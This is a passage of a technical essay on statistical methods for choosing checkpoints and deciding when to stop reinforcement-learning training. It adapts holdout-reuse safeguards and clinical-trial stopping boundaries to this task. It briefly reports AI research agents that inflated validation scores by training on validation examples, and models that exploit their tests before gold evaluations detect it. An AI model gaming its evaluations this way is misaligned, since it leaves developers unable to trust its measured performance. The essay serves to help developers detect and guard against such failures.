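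Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this bias as well as the noise in comparisons. With a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints' scores, the average excess for ten checkpoints falls from 0.049 to 0.034. The bias is also smaller when one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest, because random variation then has less effect on which one is chosen.

Keeping the top-scoring checkpoint is still sensible when all the scores are equally precise and the developer knows nothing else about the candidates, but its score is likely to be too high. A developer who reports that score will overstate the benefit of training, and one who uses it as the reference for later checks will see declines that have not happened. If the reference is the best-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints, checking another equally good one once, on new prompts, has a 14 percent chance of causing a false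 stop instead of 2.5 percent.

The remedy is to score the chosen checkpoint again on a confirmation set of prompts that played no part in the choice. Luck in the original scores doesn't carry over to these prompts, so the new score is unbiased however many checkpoints the developer compared. After ten evaluations of 1,000 answers each, a confirmation set of the same size adds only a tenth to the number of answers to score. The new score should replace the old one in any report and in later comparisons. If the developer rejects the result and tries other checkpoints on the confirmation set until one scores well, that score is biased too, because the set has been used for selection.

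### When results guide later choices

The errors described so far are fairly easy to bound as long as gold results do not influence training. In an uninterrupted run, the later checkpoints would be the same whatever the earlier gold scores had been. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the developer compares K such checkpoints on n prompts. With 95 percent confidence, every measured average is then within

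√(ln(2K / 0.05) / (2n))

of the true one. For 1,000 prompts this margin is 0.055 with 10 checkpoints and 0.073 with 1,000, so a hundred times as many checkpoints widen it by only a third.

This calculation no longer applies when a developer uses the results to change the KL penalty, revise the reward or restart from a different checkpoint. The new model then depends partly on chance features of the evaluation set, and a high score may reflect them. Statisticians call such reuse adaptive, and it can happen even if the training algorithm never uses the gold prompts, because the developer's decisions carry information from them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists checking a stopping condition among the uses that can compromise a held-out set. The effect is limited in a single run, where the decision to stop only determines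 where the sequence of checkpoints ends, but it becomes more serious when one run's results influence the next run.

Reusing a held-out set can make a useless classifier look accurate. In one simulation, researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a randomly chosen label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50 percent accuracy. They kept the attributes whose chance correlations with the label had the same sign in both sets and were large enough in both. A classifier that combined 500 of these attributes scored over 63 percent on both sets but about 50 percent on new data. The held-out score was too high because the researchers had used the held-out set to choose the attributes.

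Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives out as little information about the held-out set as possible. For each question an analyst asks, it works as follows:

1. It calculates the model's average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
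3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it answers no more questions.

If a model scores 0.80 in training and 0.79 on the held-out set, Thresholdout normally returns 0.80. If the held-out score is 0.70, it returns about 0.70 and the budget shrinks by one. In the simulation, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the useless classifier's accuracy. When 20 of the attributes were weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

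Reinforcement learning does not produce gold scores on the training prompts, so a developer cannot apply Thresholdout directly. But Dwork and colleagues note that Thresholdout's guarantee holds for any initial estimate, not just a training score. A developer could therefore label two gold sets, use the first freely for day-to-day decisions, and use Thresholdout to compare scores on the first set with scores on the second.

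With the constants in the theorem, the formal guarantee requires about 1.4 million held-out examples to answer 100 questions within 0.1 of the truth, at 95 percent confidence and with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and 10,000 examples were enough in their simulation. A developer with 1,000 human-rated answers can still apply the principle of releasing less information, but can't claim the guarantee.

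*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the easier problem of keeping an accurate record of the best score in a machine learning competition. If a submission beats the published best by more than a fixed step, the algorithm rounds the new score to a multiple of the step and publishes it as the new best. Otherwise it publishes the old best again. With a step of 0.02 and a published best of 0.60, a submission that scores 0.61 leaves the best at 0.60, while one that scores 0.66 raises it to 0.66. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the best can improve only about 50 times with this step, and participants learn little from small chance differences.

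Because the Ladder limits the information it releases, its error for k submissions and n examples grows at most like the cube root of log(k)/n. If the organizer publishes every score precisely, the error can grow like √(k/n). Blum and Hardt demonstrated the danger by submitting random answers, keeping the sets that scored better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. The combined answers were no better than guessing, but the ordinary leaderboard scored them well above chance, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

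They also offer a version that needs no preset step. It publishes a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference, which corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15 for a single test. They call this a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated use.

The Ladder is better for choosing a checkpoint than for deciding when to stop, because it reports only improvements. In the running example, if measured scores matched the true ones and the step were 0.03, it would publish new scores at d = 2, 3 and 4 and then repeat the last one. By d = 8, a quarter of the peak gain has been lost, but the output would be the same as at d = 5. A developer could investigate after a long period without improvement, but would need a separate test to tell a decline from a plateau.

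Parallel runs weaken the protection if each has its own Ladder on the same prompts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when competitors hold several accounts, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten runs that share their findings resemble one competitor with ten accounts. A single Ladder for the best checkpoint across all the runs avoids this increase but provides no feedback on the others.

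### How much reuse hurts in practice

Ordinary reuse of test sets has done less damage than the worst cases suggest. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review two large studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the Kaggle platform.

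Bertran and colleagues then tested AI research agents, which can try far more ideas than a person. The agents, based on Claude Opus, repeatedly trained models on eight datasets, including one for reward modeling, and received a validation score after each attempt. On all eight, scores on examples the agents never used stayed close to the validation scores. When the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, they did as well as with full scores, or slightly better. This restriction also guarantees a margin of error at 95 percent confidence. With 5,000 validation examples and 50 attempts, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

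The outcome changed when the team gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on unseen data. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. A developer who reads failed gold answers and writes new preference comparisons to correct them is doing something similar but less extreme, and should remove those prompts from the gold set.

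*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning models directly on test data is common. It suggests that researchers do this because they assume a comparison stays fair when every model gets the same treatment, and it questions whether the resulting rankings are valid. Even if the rankings hold for very different models, a stopping rule compares closely related models and depends on small differences, so an inflated reference score could still cause a false stop.

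*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that evaluations with several measures may be more vulnerable to repeated checking. Few submissions set a new record when only one overall score counts, but when users can weight the criteria as they like, many different models can be the best by some weighting, and each new record reveals something about the test data. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

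Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by creating thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two existing models, then combining the rules that scored well. When they got feedback on each task separately, the combined system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95 percent of trials, compared with 49 percent when the feedback was a single score. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and the paper leaves open how often normal development runs into the problem. The risk is small for a developer who checks one run 30 times, but a company that uses the same ten-part evaluation to guide hundreds of runs has more reason to replace the evaluation's prompts regularly.

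### Certifying a checkpoint

After a run ends, the developer may want a guarantee about the checkpoint they plan to release. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) explain a method called learn-then-test in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*. The method initially assumes that every candidate is unacceptable and certifies only those for which the data refute this assumption. The paper applies it to settings of a trained model, such as confidence thresholds, but the calculation works for any finite list of candidates, including checkpoints.

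The developer first defines a failure, such as a factual error that a doctor would consider serious, and sets a maximum failure rate α. Each checkpoint then answers n fresh prompts. If a checkpoint's measured failure rate is R̂ and R̂ is below α, the p-value for the hypothesis that its true rate exceeds α is at most

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

If R̂ is α or higher, p is 1. The developer then applies a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate at a chosen level δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified checkpoint has a true failure rate of at most α. Because this guarantee covers all certified checkpoints at once, the developer may choose among them by any criterion, even one that reuses the same data.

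Suppose α is 20 percent, δ is 5 percent, and each of the seven checkpoints in the running example answers 1,000 prompts. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/7, which means a measured failure rate of at most about 15.0 percent. Fixed-sequence testing instead goes through the checkpoints in an order chosen beforehand and stops at the first one that fails its test. Each test can then use the full 5 percent, which raises the cutoff to 16.1 percent. The order here is 4, 5, 3, 6, 7, 2, 8, based on an earlier evaluation with different prompts. The failure rates are invented for illustration.

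| Checkpoint | Measured failure rate | Certified by Bonferroni | Certified by fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2 | 17.5% | No | No |
| d = 3 | 15.6% | No | Yes |
| d = 4 | 14.2% | Yes | Yes |
| d = 5 | 14.5% | Yes | Yes |
| d = 6 | 15.5% | No | Yes |
| d = 7 | 17.0% | No | No |
| d = 8 | 20.3% | No | No |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies more checkpoints because it tests them in a good order. If the developer had started with d = 8, the procedure would have stopped immediately and certified nothing. The p-value formula is conservative because it is valid for any score between 0 and 1. For pass-or-fail results, an exact binomial calculation would raise the fixed-sequence cutoff to 17.8 percent and certify every checkpoint except d = 8.

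Farzaneh and Simeone compare learn-then-test with the usual practice of picking the candidate with the lowest measured error. In a simple classification experiment, they set a maximum error of 20 percent and allowed a 10 percent chance of exceeding it. Across repeated random splits of the data, the usual practice exceeded the maximum more than 10 percent of the time, while learn-then-test stayed within the allowance.

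A developer can also require a checkpoint to pass several tests, for example on both helpfulness and safety. This needs no extra correction for the number of measures, because an unacceptable checkpoint falls short on at least one measure and would have to pass that measure's test by luck to be certified. Adding measures makes certification harder under this rule, but makes false stops more common under a rule that stops when any measure falls.

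The guarantee requires prompts that had no influence on training, the list of candidates or the order of testing, so the prompts used for checks during the run are unsuitable. It covers only the kind of prompt in the sample and failures that the grader can recognize. It shows that a checkpoint meets a standard, not that the checkpoint is the best one or that training stopped at the right time. In the example, fixed-sequence testing certifies d = 6, although gold reward has already begun to fall there.

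## Stopping boundaries from clinical trials, applied to a training run

Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors increasingly prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, expecting to save lives, although no trial had shown that the drugs did. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared three of the drugs with placebo. Patients entered the main trial only if a drug had already suppressed at least 80 percent of their extra beats, so everyone who stayed on a drug was doing well on the surrogate measure, medicine's equivalent of a proxy reward.

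The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 33 had died of arrhythmia or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 taking placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but raised the overall death rate to about two and a half times the rate on placebo, with 56 deaths compared with 22.

### How the monitors stopped the trial

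The investigators had planned to test only for benefit. DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviewed the interim results, met before enrollment began and added a stopping boundary for harm. A stopping boundary is the threshold that a test statistic must cross at a given analysis to end the trial. The committee called this one advisory because it did not want to be bound by it.

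In September 1988 the committee saw its first results, with the groups labeled only X and Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The members chose not to find out which group was which and agreed to meet again in six months. If two equal groups face the same risk, the difference between their death counts has a standard error of roughly the square root of the total deaths, so this difference of 16 was about 3.4 standard errors, enough to cross the boundary for harm. But some clinics had not yet reported all their deaths. The complete counts for that date were 10 and 22, a difference of 2.1 standard errors, which would not have crossed the boundary.

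By late January the trend had worsened, and the coordinating center alerted the sponsor. The committee learned which group was which in a conference call on March 2 and asked the staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. By the time the committee met in mid-April, the checks had confirmed the results, and the results had crossed the boundary. It recommended stopping encainide and flecainide but continuing the third drug, moricizine, because patients in that part of the trial had few deaths and a slightly favorable trend.

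The trial continued with moricizine as the only active drug, and some patients now took placebo from the start. Previously, every patient had first taken an active drug to test whether it suppressed the extra beats, so nobody could tell whether the drugs caused deaths during that initial period. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly in their first two weeks on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the committee recommended stopping moricizine too.

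### Three boundaries for five looks

Group-sequential methods set a boundary for each look so that the total chance of a false positive stays at a chosen level. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives thresholds, in standard errors, for three such methods with five equally spaced looks and a two-sided error rate of 5 percent.

| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
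|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. It makes early stopping easiest, but a difference of 2.2 standard errors at the end of the trial is not significant, although it would have been with no interim looks. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold at look k of five is 2.04 × √(5/k), so it falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last, close to the ordinary 1.96. The Haybittle–Peto method uses one strict threshold, between 3 and 3.5 depending on the version, for all the interim looks and the ordinary one at the end.

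The choice of boundary would have mattered in the arrhythmia trial. The counts of 33 and 9 in April 1989 differed by about 3.7 standard errors, which exceeds the Pocock and Haybittle–Peto thresholds. A strict O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required more than five standard errors, because the trial had only about 15 percent of its expected data. According to DeMets and Lan, the trial's actual boundary resembled O'Brien–Fleming but was less conservative early on.

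*Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzed a multiple myeloma trial and found a similar disagreement over stopping for lack of benefit. With two thirds of the expected events observed, a Pocock-type boundary would have ended the trial and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have let it continue, even though the treatment effect was almost the same in the two analyses.

### Error spending

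These boundaries assume that the statistician knows the number of looks in advance and spaces them evenly. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, the committee used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for seven looks but met on calendar dates, so the amount of new data varied from one look to the next. At the sixth look, the difference in survival was 2.82 standard errors, above the threshold of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. Critics later asked what the committee should have done if it had wanted an extra meeting.

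Lan and DeMets answered with error spending, which divides a fixed total probability of a false positive among the looks according to how much information has accumulated. Information is the inverse of the variance of the estimated effect. The information fraction t is the share of the planned total collected so far, usually patients when comparing averages and deaths when comparing survival. A spending function α(t) gives the cumulative error allowed by that point. For a total error α, the function that approximates O'Brien–Fleming is

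α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the ordinary two-sided threshold, 1.96 for a total of 5 percent. The Pocock version is

α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

| Information fraction | Error spent, O'Brien–Fleming type | Error spent, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

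At each look, the statistician sets the threshold so that the chance of crossing it for the first time equals the newly released error. An extra look only requires reading the function at another point. (In Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, the first formula has the one-sided threshold in place of the two-sided one. Used as printed, it would spend twice the intended total.)

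The method still needs an estimate of the final amount of information. The arrhythmia trial's planners first expected 425 sudden deaths and later 300. The 42 events in the two stopped drug groups and their controls are 10 percent of the first figure and 14 percent of the second. This probably explains why DeMets and Lan report that the stop came at under 10 percent of the expected events, while DeMets and Friedman report 15 percent.

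A committee could also abuse the flexibility by adding looks when a result approaches the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that a determined effort to do this can at worst double the error rate, but has very little effect with the usual functions. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* applies the same functions to A/B tests, in which a company runs a randomized comparison of two versions of a product.

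### From patients to checkpoints

Much of this apparatus has a counterpart in training.

| Clinical trial | Training run | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Interim analysis | Look | A developer can schedule one at any checkpoint |
| Patients or deaths observed | Graded answers | Grades describe only the checkpoint that produced the answers |
| Control group | Reference checkpoint | The developer can replace the reference during the run |
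| Treatment | New checkpoint | It changes between looks |
| Surrogate measure | Proxy reward | Training optimizes it directly |

The developer's task is in some respects easier than that of the people running a trial. Both checkpoints can answer the same prompts, whereas most patients can receive only one treatment. The developer can also choose how much information to collect at each look by grading more answers, while a trial may have to wait for deaths to occur. But if the gold measure is a rare failure, such as a dangerous medical error, the number of failures limits the information much as the number of deaths does in a trial.

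Late data can also mislead a developer. If graders finish the easy prompts first, an early comparison may cover an unrepresentative set, so the developer should wait for all the grades or compare only matched pairs. A developer who takes the first reference checkpoint after a warm-up period cannot see harm that occurred during the warm-up, a gap similar to the two weeks without a placebo group in the first arrhythmia trial. In the legal reasoning run described earlier, accuracy was already falling by step 45.

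### Why pooled results hide a decline

The most serious difference concerns the data from earlier looks. In a trial with equal groups of new patients at each look, the statistic at look k is

Z(k) = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_k) / √k

where each Z on the right comes from one group of patients. Pooling makes sense because all the patients received the same treatment. The model that Stallard and colleagues use for the boundaries gives every look the same true effect. Even in medicine this is only approximate. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) describe a trial of hormone therapy in women with heart disease in which the relative risk of coronary disease was 1.8 after one year and 0.99 after four.

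In training, each checkpoint is a different policy (a rule for choosing answers), and the developer wants to know about the current one. Suppose the developer in the running example compares the model with the starting model at every whole-number distance from d = 1, using 1,000 new answers from each, and pools the results. The average gain over all comparisons so far is 0.78 at d = 6 and d = 7 and 0.77 at d = 8, while the current checkpoint's gain drops from 0.850 at d = 6 to 0.673 at d = 8.

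The pooled test statistic looks even better, rising from 46 standard errors at d = 7 to 49 at d = 8, because data keep accumulating and every checkpoint is still better than the starting model. A trial statistician would read this as overwhelming evidence of benefit.

The developer should therefore test each new checkpoint against a good recent one, using new grades for both and no data from earlier looks. This also removes the usual reason for very strict early thresholds. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries start high partly because early results in a trial rest on few patients. The first look of a training run can be as precise as the last, so a constant threshold like Pocock's is the natural starting point.

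Within a single look, pooling is valid, because both checkpoints stay fixed while the graders work. Trial methods apply there almost unchanged.

### Stopping for futility

Trials also stop when a positive result has become unlikely. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula

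CP = Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

where z is the current result in standard errors, t is the information fraction, and θ is the final result expected under the assumed effect. In a trial with 85 percent power, θ is 3.0 if the planned effect is real. If the result halfway through is only 0.3 standard errors, the conditional power is Φ(−0.35), or 36 percent. Many trials treat a value below 20 percent as grounds for stopping.

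Conditional power depends heavily on the assumption about future data. If the statistician assumes that the weak trend seen so far will continue, the conditional power in this example drops below 2 percent. In LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial, the monitors calculated conditional power from the current trend, got 10 percent and recommended ending enrollment. Enrollment ended, but the final analysis, which included more data, found a statistically significant benefit. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that the conditional power at the time of the decision was about 62 percent under the originally planned effect. They recommend using the planned effect for the main calculation, because a rule based on the current trend can discard too many effective treatments. With six looks at the data, a current-trend rule raises the chance of missing a real effect from 10 to 31 percent.

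A developer can use conditional power to reduce grading. Suppose a look will compare 1,000 answers from each of two checkpoints and signal a decline if the new one is at least 2.57 standard errors worse. Halfway through grading, the two are level. Even if the true decline is as large as the one between d = 4 and d = 7 in the running example, the full comparison now has only about a 3.5 percent chance of signaling it. The developer can cancel the remaining grades and continue training with little loss of sensitivity.

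Grading can also stop early when the full comparison looks nearly certain to signal a decline. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) traces this method to Lan and colleagues in 1982. As grades arrive, the developer calculates the probability that the full comparison will signal a decline, assuming that the two checkpoints are equally good. If the developer acts as soon as this probability exceeds 90 percent, the false-positive rate for that look increases by at most a factor of 1/0.9. Koning and van Meer also show how to track any fixed-size test continuously without losing power, provided the tester treats the intermediate values as progress and waits for the full sample before deciding.

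Conditional power cannot show whether the training run itself has become futile, because θ describes a fixed effect and the model keeps changing. To judge that, a developer would have to forecast the rest of the gold curve, which is difficult from a few early checkpoints. The question is still useful, because at d = 4 in the running example, further training can add at most 0.005 to gold reward, less than any practical evaluation could detect.

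### Ten looks at the running example

Suppose the developer looks at every whole-number distance d from 1 to 10 and accepts a 5 percent total chance of a false stop. At each look, graders score 1,000 new answers from the current checkpoint and 1,000 from a reference checkpoint. The reference is the previous checkpoint through d = 4, and the d = 4 checkpoint after that. Because all the labels are fresh, the looks are independent, and each can have a false-positive rate of 0.51 percent. The developer therefore stops the run when the current checkpoint is at least 2.57 standard errors worse than the reference.

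With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is 0.045, so the run stops at a measured fall of 0.115. This almost equals the true fall between d = 4 and d = 7, so the rule has an even chance of stopping the run at d = 7. With 4,000 answers, the standard error halves and a measured fall of 0.057 is enough. The true fall reaches 0.057 between d = 6.2 and d = 6.3, but the run usually continues to d = 7 because checks happen only at whole-number distances.

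| Stopping point | 1,000 answers per checkpoint | 4,000 answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| d = 5 or earlier | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| d = 6 | 5% | 23% |
| d = 7 | 48% | 76% |
| d = 8 or later | 47% | 0.4% |
| Average share of peak gain at the stop | 82% | 88% |

The extra labels add six percentage points of the peak gain. By d = 7, the larger evaluation has used 56,000 graded answers and the smaller one 14,000.

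Dividing the allowed error unevenly among the looks helps only a little. The model improves quickly during the first four looks, so the rule would rarely stop the run then. The developer could allow those looks 0.1 percent each, with a threshold of 3.09, and divide the remaining 4.6 percent equally among the last six, which lowers their threshold to 2.42. With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, this raises the chance of stopping at d = 7 from 50 to 56 percent.

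Fresh labels also make the timing flexible. If the proxy reward jumps, the developer can add a look immediately, because nothing seen so far affects the chance errors in labels not yet collected. The total error stays within 5 percent as long as the allowances for all looks, planned and unplanned, add up to at most 5 percent. Trial statisticians have long used adaptive designs, which let investigators change the plan midway without raising the error rate. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, prove that these designs are formally equivalent to tests based on e-values, a newer measure of evidence for data that people inspect as they arrive.

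### What rollback changes

When the monitors stopped encainide and flecainide, they protected future patients but could do nothing for those who had already died. By contrast, a developer who stops a training run at d = 8 can load the checkpoint from d = 4 and recover 99 percent of the peak gain. The developer loses only the computing time spent since that checkpoint, about half of the run.

This makes a strict threshold more acceptable than in a trial, and it reduces the value of the 42,000 additional labels in the previous example. But a team that deletes old checkpoints to save storage may have no suitable checkpoint left when the stopping rule triggers.

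Restoring old weights also leaves some kinds of harm in place:

- Users may already have relied on the later model, as they did in the three days before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update.
- An agent that trains with access to real computer systems may have deleted files, sent messages or exposed private data.
- The later model may have written training data for other models, or answers that raters compared to build the next reward model. The developer must find and remove these separately.
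- The problem may be older than the checkpoint. If a model began to exploit its tests before the gold evaluation could detect it, the apparently healthy reference may already have the habit.

The last case is the hardest to notice because the developer picks the best checkpoint using the same gold scores that failed to reveal the hack. When a specific hack causes the decline, the developer should therefore search the earlier checkpoints for that hack before choosing one.

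### Reversing the burden of proof

Under the ten-look rule, training continues until there is good evidence of a decline. A developer could instead stop training unless the latest step shows evidence of improvement.

In the running example, suppose graders again score 1,000 new answers from each of two checkpoints, this time the current and previous ones. Training continues only if the current checkpoint scores at least 1.645 standard errors higher, the threshold for a one-sided 5 percent test. When the run stops, the developer keeps the current checkpoint.

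| Latest step | True gain | Gain in standard errors | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 to 2 | 0.223 | 5.0 | >99% |
| d = 2 to 3 | 0.118 | 2.6 | 84% |
| d = 3 to 4 | 0.050 | 1.1 | 30% |
| d = 4 to 5 | −0.0004 | 0.0 | 5% |
| d = 5 to 6 | −0.041 | −0.9 | 0.5% |

The run stops at d = 3 in 16 percent of cases, at d = 4 in 59 percent and at d = 5 in 24 percent. Without any rollback, all three checkpoints have at least 94 percent of the peak gain, and the average is 98 percent. A typical run ends after four looks and 8,000 graded answers.

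The rule does well here because the gold curve is flat near its peak, so gains become too small to detect at about the point where they stop mattering. A decline, by contrast, has to be fairly large before it can be detected.

Repeated looks now have the opposite effect on errors. The rule would continue from d = 4 to d = 8 only if it found false gains at d = 5, 6 and 7, which has a probability of less than one in a million. But every look is another chance to stop a run that is still improving. If the developer looked at every half unit of distance instead of every unit, each step would bring a smaller gain, and the run would typically stop at d = 2.5, with 88 percent of the peak gain. Each comparison should therefore span enough training for a worthwhile gain to show up.

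When a developer collects few labels, noise also makes the rule that waits for a decline stop training too late and the rule that requires a gain stop it too early. With only 250 answers per checkpoint, the first rule does not reach an even chance of stopping the run until d = 8.1. The second stops at d = 2 in a fifth of runs and at d = 3 in half of them.

A rule based on confidence intervals falls between the two. DeMets and colleagues consider repeated confidence intervals probably the most useful method for monitoring a negative trend. These intervals are wider than usual to allow for the number of looks. Monitors can declare harm when the whole interval is on the wrong side of zero, and can consider stopping when it contains no benefit large enough to matter. Suppose a developer compares 4,000 answers per checkpoint and the estimated change from d = 4 to d = 5 is zero. With the ten-look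 threshold, the interval runs from −0.057 to 0.057, so a developer who would continue only for a gain of at least 0.06 can stop. With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, the interval would run from −0.115 to 0.115, and that gain would still be possible.

### Choosing where the burden should lie

Trial monitors usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In a trial of the drug metoprolol in heart failure, the boundary for benefit was 3.5 standard errors at the interim analyses, while the boundary for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3. Doctors already used such drugs after heart attacks but had avoided them in heart failure because they might be harmful.

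Monitors require more or less evidence of harm depending on who uses the treatment and what else it does. In a trial that gave heart attack patients the drug enalapril by injection, 11.0 percent died, compared with 10.2 percent on placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the results ruled out a useful benefit. Few doctors gave the drug that way, so the committee stopped the trial. In a trial of milrinone for heart failure, the monitors let a worse trend continue until it crossed the boundary for harm, with 168 deaths on milrinone and 127 on placebo. Milrinone improved heart function and patients' ability to exercise, and some patients might have accepted a higher risk of death for those benefits.

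Another reason to wait for strong evidence in the arrhythmia trial was that many doctors outside it were prescribing the drugs, and weak evidence might not have persuaded them to stop. A developer rarely has to persuade outsiders before ending a training run, and nobody depends on the unfinished model. Developers therefore have less need to prove a decline than the trial's investigators had to prove harm, and the choice depends mainly on the consequences of each error.

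Requiring proof of a decline before stopping makes sense when rollback works, extra training is cheap and real gains may arrive slowly. Suppose a healthy run improves by only 0.01 per look, with a standard error of 0.045. The rule that requires proof of a gain to continue would have about a 92 percent chance of stopping the run at any given look, so it would almost certainly lose the later improvement. It would also stop any run that plateaued for a long time before improving again.

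Requiring proof of a gain is better when the proxy has known weaknesses, earlier runs with the same reward declined, or harm during training would be hard to reverse. Evidence from related work can justify shifting the burden of proof partway through. The monitors of a beta-carotene trial saw more lung cancer among treated patients. The result did not meet their stopping criteria, but they recommended ending treatment because a Finnish trial had recently found the same thing. A developer would likewise be right to act on weaker evidence than the original plan required if a sister run had just begun to exploit its tests.

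The burden of proof can differ between measures in the same run. The developer might continue training unless there is clear evidence that helpfulness has declined, but might also require evidence that the safety failure rate has not risen by more than a set margin. Under that safety rule, finding no problem in a small safety evaluation is not enough to justify further training.

### Do early stops exaggerate the result?

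Critics of early stopping point out that trials stopped for benefit tend to overstate it, since a trial is more likely to cross the boundary when chance has favored the treatment. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with one interim look and a threshold of 2.782 standard errors. Among those that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was about two thirds of the observed reduction. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* gives a similar real-world estimate, an average overstatement of about 30 percent.

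Stricter thresholds reduced the bias only slightly, far less than more data did. The typical simulated trial had 72 events when it stopped, and its observed risk reduction was 15 percentage points too high. In trials modeled on a large blood pressure study, with a median of 588 events, the excess was 2.3 points. Fewer than 1 percent of the stopped trials had a harmful treatment, so the direction of the observed effect was almost always right. Not every trial that stops early exaggerates the effect. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a stroke trial that stopped with a quarter of its planned patients and an odds ratio of 2.24 in favor of surgery to remove the clot. The odds ratio was 2.28 when the investigators added the patients who had enrolled in the meantime.

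The rule that waits for a decline has the same bias in reverse, because it stops when the evidence looks worst. In the running example, with 1,000 answers per checkpoint, the runs that stop at d = 7 have an average measured fall of 0.151, while the true fall is 0.115. A run that stops at d = 6 must have a measured fall of at least 0.115, nearly three times the true fall. A developer who believed that figure might discard a reward model that needed only a small repair.

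Under the rule that requires a gain, the measured gains of accepted steps are inflated. The true gain from d = 3 to d = 4 is 0.050, but training continues past d = 4 only if the measured gain is at least 0.074. Adding up the measured gains would therefore overstate what training achieved.

Neither bias makes stopping the wrong decision, and scoring the two checkpoints again on new prompts corrects the estimate. It is harder to learn what would have happened after the stopping point. A trial stopped for benefit loses years of follow-up that might have revealed late side effects. Similarly, a run stopped near its peak shows little about how steeply quality would have fallen or whether it would have recovered. A developer planning many runs with the same reward may therefore let one continue past its stopping point, where this is safe, and use its gold evaluations to set the boundaries for the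 others.

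## Detecting a decline while training continues

The ten-look rule evaluates each checkpoint using only the grades from that look. A decline usually continues once it has started, so several mildly bad looks in a row can be stronger evidence than any one of them. But pooling every result since the start of training would hide it, and the developer doesn't know when the decline began.

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) describe an observer who watches a series whose distribution changes at an unknown time and must report the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. In their opening example, the mean of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500. The change isn't visible in a plot of the series, but a detection rule finds it at about observation 1,000.

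### Stopping after consecutive falls

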